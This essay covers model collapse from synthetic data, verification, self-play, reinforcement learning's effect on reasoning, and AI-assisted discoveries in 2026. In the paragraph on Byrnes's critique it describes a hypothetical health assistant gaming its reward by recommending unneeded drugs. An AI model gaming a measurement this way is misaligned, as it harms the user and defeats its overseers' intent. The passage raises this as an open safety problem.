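Language models did better than the theory predicted. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models with between 9 million and 125 million weights on short children's stories, and error stayed level or fell when they kept the original stories in the training data. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those stories, so the experiment is weak evidence about what happens to rare content in human writing. In models trained on pictures of faces, error rose slowly even when the data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared.

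Other theorists define collapse differently and reach gloomier conclusions. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that even 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This doesn't contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who define collapse as error that grows without limit. A model can stop improving without getting worse, which is roughly what the fourth column of the table describes.

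*AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) describes a 2026 study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* that changes the training rule instead of the data. *ForTIFAI* (Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) had already set out the same method. A model is usually more confident about text it wrote than about text it has never seen, so the rule sets the usual pretraining penalty to zero for any token to which the model already gives a probability above a threshold such as 0.9. The model then learns only from the less predictable tokens.

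The bell curve shows why this rule helps. Leaving out the one number in each 100 that lies closest to the centre cancels the 1% loss of variance. Leaving out too many makes the variance grow without limit, and Shabgahi and colleagues saw this in a simulation when they set the threshold too low. In their language experiments, the share of human text fell from 100% to about 15% over six rounds, and models trained with the new rule could be trained on more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before their performance dropped. The rule delays collapse but can't restore a fact that has already been lost. Developers can use it without knowing which pages AI wrote, which is a large practical advantage because they often can't tell.

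King's College London researchers think a single data point from the outside world might be enough to prevent collapse (*Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'*, 2026). In the bell-curve example, adding one new number from the original curve to each round's 100 would keep the expected variance at about two-thirds of its starting value.

### Why checking changes the result

Checking can improve the training text as well as limit the damage, because it adds information that the model didn't have. Suppose a model answers 30% of questions correctly, and a program accepts every right answer and a tenth of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the program keeps 30 right and 7 wrong, so 81% of the next model's training text is correct. A check that accepted answers at random would leave the figure at 30%. People in Thompson and colleagues' experiment benefited similarly from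 seeing their predecessors' scores, even though transmission fidelity was poor.

*Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) tested this on arithmetic. A new model trained on 10 million unchecked machine-written examples did worse than its predecessor, despite having 50 times as many examples to learn from. With a perfect check, accuracy nearly doubled. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which training on a checked selection of synthetic data worked better than training on the full human-written set.

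The gains depend on how reliable the check is. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) shows that in linear models, retraining on checked output eventually pulls a model towards whatever the checker treats as correct. If the checker makes mistakes, the early improvement levels off and may reverse. Filtering also only selects from a model's output, so it can't restore anything the model has stopped producing. Checked synthetic data can therefore extend the stock of written knowledge much further in mathematics and programming, where answers are easier to check reliably, than in history or medicine.

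### Go with and without human games

A program can check its own play in a board game because the rules determine who wins. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. DeepMind had first trained a neural network to predict the moves of strong human players in about 30 million positions, and the program then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero, built in 2017, was given only the rules and began with random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi as well as Go.

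AlphaZero's network takes a position and estimates which moves are promising and who will win. A search program uses these estimates to look several moves ahead, so it usually chooses better moves than the network would alone. Training adjusts the network to match the search's choices and the actual result of the game. The improved network then makes the search stronger, so the network still has a slightly better player to learn from.

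DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games alone. It predicted human experts' moves better than the self-taught network did, but lost to it. Human records were a useful starting point for learning Go, but imitating them was a poor goal, and the program eventually didn't need them.

Few other activities suit learning by self-play as well as Go does. A computer can simulate the game perfectly, since nothing outside the board matters, and every game ends with a winner. A program that plays itself wins about half its games, so it avoids the long wait for a first success that can make reinforcement learning fail elsewhere. AlphaGo Zero played about 19 games a second, whereas a doctor testing a treatment may wait years for one result.

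In mathematics, an AI system can practice by writing formal proofs and having a program check them. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, first learned from about 100,000 human proofs, then generated 100 million more while working with such a checker.

### "The era of experience"

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, think AI in general should follow this path. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that imitating people can make a system competent at many things but probably not better than people at the most important ones. In mathematics, programming and science, they write, models have used up or will soon use up most of the human data that could improve them. New theorems and technologies aren't in that data. Synthetic data from a fixed procedure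 won't solve this, because a strong learner soon outgrows the procedure.

Silver and Sutton want agents that learn continuously over months or years, act in the world, and get rewards from the consequences. At present, people often score a model's answer by whether it looks good. Silver and Sutton argue that a model trained this way can't discover a strategy that its judges undervalue. A health assistant could instead learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a tutor from exam results.

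To show why text isn't enough, they imagine training a system on the reasoning of earlier periods. A system trained on 300-year-old text might have explained physical problems by Newton's laws, and one trained on 5,000-year-old text might have explained them by spirits. People got past each way of thinking by testing it, and a system that can't test its ideas would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

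This is a strong argument against the imitation claim, but it doesn't show that text limits a system that later learns from practice, since human writing also records how people tested and overturned earlier ideas. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that game-playing programs never moved from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones, and that training on human text supplied the breadth those programs lacked. They expect agents that act in the real world to combine this breadth with learning from practice, using rewards that a user can adjust, but they haven't yet demonstrated this.

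Steven Byrnes also expects powerful AI to learn for itself, but in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* he strongly disputes that its designers already know, even in outline, how to make it follow instructions or care about people. A learner that optimises a measurement will look for ways to raise it. A health assistant rewarded for a low resting heart rate, for example, could recommend drugs its user doesn't need. Byrnes expects patches for such problems to hold in ordinary cases but fail in extreme ones. If he is right, the method could work very well and still be a bad idea because it is unsafe.

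Silver and Sutton have since started companies. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build superintelligence with methods from game-playing AI. It had a valuation of $5 billion by September 2026, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Sutton co-founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they call synthetic data "a big mistake" because the world is far more complex than any simulator and a learner must keep correcting itself. Their objection seems right for a robot or a business but too sweeping for arithmetic, where checked synthetic data works.

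### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or bring them out?

Companies already follow pretraining with reinforcement learning on problems that have checkable answers. This raises scores, but researchers disagree about whether the model has learned to do anything new. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues reported that base models, which have only been pretrained, caught up with their reinforcement-trained versions when both had enough attempts at each problem.

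In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), reinforcement learning apparently taught a model with 1.5 billion weights to solve 29 school mathematics problems that it had previously got wrong. However, the original model solved all 29 at least once when given 64 attempts at each.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Given 64 attempts, or talkie's 100 at each programming problem, even a model that rarely succeeds will often get one right, and it may sometimes reach the right number by faulty reasoning. Someone who can't check the answers can't tell which ones are right, so raising a 5% success rate to 90% is a large practical gain, even if it counts as bringing out an existing ability.

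It takes surprisingly little to get a base model to reason. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, forced the base model Olmo-3-7B to begin every answer with a full stop, two line breaks and the word "Okay". Its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version that had been through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning had raised the model's chance of starting this way by itself from 14% to 65%.

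Wang and colleagues traced the effect to the last stage of training before reinforcement learning, where "Okay" opens 83% of the machine-written examples of reasoning. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of that text and retrained the model. When its answers started with "Chicken", the retrained model reached 37.2% accuracy, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited text. The model had come to associate the word with careful step-by-step work because such work usually followed it in the training text. So the model had learned how to reason from text, including synthetic text, and reinforcement learning mainly taught it when to do so.

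On harder problems, a good opening gives only part of the gain from reinforcement learning. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a model with 4 billion weights on 120 problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition. Reinforcement learning raised the model's success rate per attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of this gain.

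The researchers then ran both models side by side, using the trained model's token wherever the two preferred different next tokens and the base model's token everywhere else. This recovered 90.5% of the gain, although only 4% of the tokens came from the trained model. But the answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4% is about 250 choices per answer. The base model couldn't make these choices well by itself, since using its own preferred tokens at the same points recovered only about half the gain.

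Practice can also narrow what a model tries, much as repeated copying does. Among 16 answers to the same problem, the trained model used about three different openings, while the base model used nearly 16. Given 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 61.4% of the problems and the mixture of the two models solved 67.5%.

None of these researchers controlled all of the base model's training text, so they couldn't rule out that it contained similar problems. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this by generating all the training text themselves. They trained models with 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens of word problems requiring two to ten arithmetic steps, and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

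On problems of the length seen in pretraining, reinforcement learning raised the success rate per attempt but not the share of problems solved within 128 attempts. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 steps, which the base model solved only occasionally, raised that share and also helped with problems of 15 to 20 steps, which the base model almost never solved. The largest improvement was 42 percentage points. Practice therefore added ability when the tasks were just beyond what the model could already do.

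A second experiment varied how much the model had read about a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. When simple problems in that setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining text, later practice there did not transfer the skills the model had learned elsewhere. At 1%, the skills transferred, even for problems with 20 steps.

These results explain much of the disagreement, because Yue and others had mostly tested models on familiar kinds of mathematics and code. They also fit the starting-point claim well, since practice worked where pretraining had already made some success possible. Each success can slightly extend the range of problems a model can solve. The models were tiny and the problems were all arithmetic, so it is still unknown how far a large model could get by repeating this process.

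### Training with almost no human data

A few projects try to reduce the human contribution further. In R-Zero, from 2025, one copy of a language model invents problems that are hard for a second copy, which then learns by solving them. According to *SPADE* (2026), progress levels off after a few rounds. R-Zero has no outside judge, and treats the second copy's most common answer as correct. As the problems got harder, the share of these answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63%. This is the same difficulty with an imperfect checker, and generating more problems doesn't solve it.

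Absolute Zero, also from 2025, has a model invent programming problems and checks the answers by running the programs. The "zero" refers only to the problems, since the model had already gone through ordinary pretraining on human text, as had the models in R-Zero.

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, used no human text. One network, the generator, writes programs for a universal Turing machine, a simple design that can run any program a computer can. The other, the learner, tries to predict the programs' output token by token. The generator earns reward for output at the edge of what the learner can predict, so the material gets harder as the learner improves.

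Neither network trained on real-world data, yet the more computing power the researchers used for this game, the better the learner predicted several real datasets. The improvement followed a regular curve. The learner could also pick up a new pattern from examples in its input, as ordinary language models do, and the system found some recognisable mathematical sequences.

The work is an early demonstration, and the model's predictions, though better than before, are still far from good. But the work suggests that some of the general skill of finding patterns, which language models otherwise get from human text, can come from computation alone. Computation can't supply facts about particular things, such as which plants are poisonous or who owns a piece of land. A system that starts without text would have to learn these by observing the world or asking someone who knows.

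## What deployed systems add to human knowledge

Commercial AI systems combine pretraining on human text with practice on checkable problems, and their users give them direction. Some prominent researchers argued in 2025 that such systems only pass on what people have already discovered. The discoveries of 2026 are hard to reconcile with that claim, but it is much less clear which of pretraining, practice and user direction produced them.

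### The cultural-technology view

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues compare large models to writing, print and libraries, which let people use what others have learned. They also compare models to markets. The price of copper sums up what thousands of miners and traders know, and a builder can act on it without hearing that a mine has flooded. A model sums up a huge body of writing in a similarly incomplete but usable form, so someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

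Farrell and colleagues think that finding things out requires acting on the world, building a picture of it and revising the picture when events contradict it, as people and animals do. In their view, a language model produces likely text and has no conception of truth, so it should do best on familiar matters and worst on new ones. They accept that a machine could one day make discoveries as people do, but in 2025 they thought every existing system was very far from doing so. They also allow that models might reveal patterns across human writing that no individual has noticed. That is a large concession, since an unnoticed pattern can be a discovery even if all the writing it comes from already existed.

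The best-known experiments behind this view compared children with models that are now out of date. In 2023 Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik asked people and language models how to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot with a round base or a stove. People associate rulers with compasses, but only the teapot works. On a set of such problems, children aged three to seven picked the useful object about 85% of the time and adults about 96%. GPT-4 managed about 76%, and an OpenAI model released a few months earlier about 9%. In an earlier study, Kosoy and colleagues used a box that lights up when the right object, or pair of objects, is placed on top. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by trying things, while the language models of 2022 did badly.

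The jump from 9% to 76% already suggested that the models weren't close to a fixed limit. ARC-AGI-3 is a harder test of the same ability. It is a set of small games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70% on the standard setup, according to results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

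Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi restated the view in May 2026 in *AI as Social Technology*, which calls it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. This is mostly a claim about what kind of thing a model is, so a high score on games doesn't refute it. Looking for answers that no person had is a better way to test whether models only pass knowledge on.

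### Hundreds of open problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 open problems in mathematics and computer science. It withdrew three of them the next day because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

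*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives the fullest outside count. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 234, which is roughly one in 17 of the problems it was given. It also solved special cases of another hundred. About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, which a fast computer can sometimes find by trying many cases. Most of the others establish general statements, which can't be done by trying cases.

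People gave the model very little direction on each problem. Most results came from one prompt to one agent, as Dent reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, and Leech and colleagues put its cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000. People did more for the ten results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August, because they prepared the manuscripts with the model. But mathematicians had posed all the problems, and a list of 4,000 questions worth answering is itself a product of culture. OpenAI also published the prompts for only ten of the October proofs, so outsiders can't check the other prompts for hints.

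The model drew on the literature. In May another OpenAI result had disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's guess about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes the Cambridge mathematician Tim Gowers as saying that the model "made use of some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but that nobody should credit the solution itself to a human. Human mathematicians also build on existing work, and a standard that gave no credit for recombining known results would disqualify most mathematicians.

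Retrieval differs from recombination, and people have mistaken it for discovery before. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, explained that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions, which was useful and is what Farrell and colleagues would expect of a cultural technology. Retrieval is a much less plausible explanation for the October 2026 results, because they include solutions to 90 problems from a list of the 500 most important in mathematics, and specialists would probably have known if those had already been solved.

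Outsiders know least about the part that practice played. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about language models, points out in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026) that OpenAI described neither the model's design nor its training. He says the system could be a step towards general AI or a clever use of Lean and synthetic data that works only where a program can check the answer. The count of attempted problems implies that the model made no publishable progress on about 91% of them, so Marcus goes too far when he adds that nobody knows anything about the failure rate. But his main objection holds, because a model that had practised on millions of machine-checked proofs could have produced the same manuscripts as one that had mostly read mathematics.

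### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 says where a certain function equals zero, and it limits how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. If it is true, the number of primes below *x* differs from a standard estimate by less than

√*x* ln *x* / 8π

for every *x* above 2,657. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula guarantees that the estimate is off by at most 1.1 million, or 0.003%.

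On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had made with Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean with no readable paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers certified it within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted every step.

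Human direction mattered far more here than in October. According to Quanta Magazine's reporter, the result seems to have required Alpöge's expertise. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) contrasts Alpöge's months of guided work with OpenAI's single prompts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge on who contributed what.

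The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 for an easier relative of the hypothesis, which concerns equations in finite number systems. To limit the number *N* of solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial with a zero repeated *m* times at every solution. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeats, so *N* is at most *d*/*m*. Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero. Alpöge writes that he was combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and that he steered the work to the right analogue of that setting. There, chaining together many copies of a transformation called a theta lift could supply the missing repeats. Claude suggested that the chain for a sum over the numbers up to *X* should have √*X* links, or a thousand for a sum up to a million. Alpöge expected this to make mathematicians "fall out of their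 chairs". He says that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

Alpöge's timeline starts with a result from OpenAI's October release, a determinant related to Stepanov's method, and ends on 16 November. Within six weeks, a person and a rival company's AI system had used a result published by a machine. This is a small case of AI systems taking part in transmission, which Bakshi had said no system did in early 2026.

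The proof also relies heavily on older work. Torres reports a comment by the number theorist Filippo Nuccio that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. In March, Terence Tao of UCLA had said that mathematicians prized the problem partly because they were fairly sure it needed a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contains such ideas. If it turns out to rest on a new connection, defenders of the cultural-technology view can describe that connection as a pattern in existing work that nobody had noticed. But if their view allows a device for passing on knowledge to solve the most famous open problem in mathematics, it no longer rules out much.

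### Protein designs and a disputed enzyme

Unlike a proof, which can be checked on a computer, a new protein has to be made and tested. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) that its general-purpose models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to all five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to a Nature news report that UA.News summarised in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*. Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak found in 2001 that about one in 10<sup>11</sup> random proteins could bind ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. The two rates aren't strictly comparable because the targets differ, but chance clearly can't explain a rate of 11%.

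The skill behind these designs came partly from decades of biologists' measurements of natural proteins. Specialised biology models also helped to supply sequences and choose candidates, and it is unclear how well GPT-6.2 would have done without them. Nearly nine in ten designs failed, so the model evidently couldn't tell beforehand which would work, and researchers had to find out by testing them in the laboratory. Silver and Sutton's argument for learning from the real world applies well here, since the answer wasn't in any existing text.

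Even the basic history of a discovery can be hard to establish, as with another biological result. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes. Together the agents searched for about 20,000 hours, which would be about ten years of full-time work for one person. As of early October, nobody knew what the system does.

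Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, October 2026). He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, September 2026).

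The agents may have made the same discovery independently. Both groups were looking for the same kind of thing, and scientists have often reached the same result separately, as Darwin and Wallace did with natural selection. People may also have directed the agents to promising places, or the Copenhagen conversations may have reached the model in some way that Anthropic doesn't know about. The enzyme's DNA sequence would be the same in every case, so it can't show why the agents examined it. Only Anthropic has the prompts, the agents' logs and the training data.

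Outsiders have the same difficulty separating the effects of text, practice and direction in every result here. Zhang, Neubig and Yue could separate the effects of reading and practice on arithmetic because they generated all the training text themselves. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic knows which papers their models read, what problems they practised on, or how often staff tried again with a better prompt. The companies also choose which successes to announce. Watching these systems work can show that text, practice and direction together produce new knowledge, but not how much would be left if one of them were missing. For the Riemann hypothesis, nobody has reported what Claude does without Alpöge.

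### Strategies that people learn from machines

A discovery joins human culture only if people can learn it and pass it on. Brinkmann and colleagues tested this with their network of paths. People on their own almost never found the best strategy because it starts with losses. Their odds of taking a path with three losses were about 30% of the odds under random play.

In another 15 populations, the first generation had five people and three machine players. The machines practised by trial and error on 1,000 networks in less than five minutes, while the people practised on six networks. Later generations contained only people. They could see how well a few members of the previous generation had scored and choose one to learn from. They knew that some might be machines, but not which ones. In the second generation, 90% chose a machine.

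All 15 populations learned the strategy, and nine still had it in the fifth generation. By then every participant's line of teachers led back to a machine. In each later generation, between 30% and 50% of people could explain in writing that one should accept losses, so many understood the strategy and weren't just repeating moves. These populations' average lead over those without machines shrank from about 405 points in the second generation to 229 in the fifth.

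Brinkmann and colleagues say the strategy was permanently preserved in the nine populations, but "permanently" is too strong for five generations. The number of populations with the strategy fell from 15 to nine over three generations, a loss of about 16% per generation. At that rate, only one or two would still have it after ten more generations. The loss might slow down, because a skill that most people in a group have is hard to lose, but the experiment was too short to tell.

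Go offers a longer record with real experts. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues published an analysis of 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, using a strong program to estimate the quality of each. Quality changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo's victory in 2016. Players also made previously unseen moves more often, and these moves became better. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found that the improvement was largest in the opening and among younger players. Some of the gain is probably recall, because openings recur and players can memorise a program's choices there, whereas later positions are nearly always new. Brinkmann and colleagues cite work suggesting that the changes in opening play look less alien when compared with the game's long history.

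Chess players have learned ideas as well as moves from AI systems. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero's network that were missing from human games, and showed four leading grandmasters a few examples. All four then did better on new positions that called for the same concepts. Four players are too few to tell how many such concepts people can learn, or whether they would teach them to others.

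Brinkmann and colleagues propose that a machine's discovery lasts among people if they would rarely make it themselves, can learn it, and can see that it works. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, doesn't meet the second condition. Biologists use its predictions constantly, but they haven't learned from it how to predict a shape by eye. If the program disappeared, they would still have the stored predictions but couldn't make new ones.

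The mathematics that AI systems produced in 2026 may or may not add to human knowledge. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find some. OpenAI says it will pay for workshops to help them do so. The Riemann proof is much harder to understand. Experts told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline makes no sense to them, and Torres notes that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At ten pages a day, which is fast for difficult mathematics, one reader would need 68 years. Alpöge expects the proof to be greatly simplified soon.
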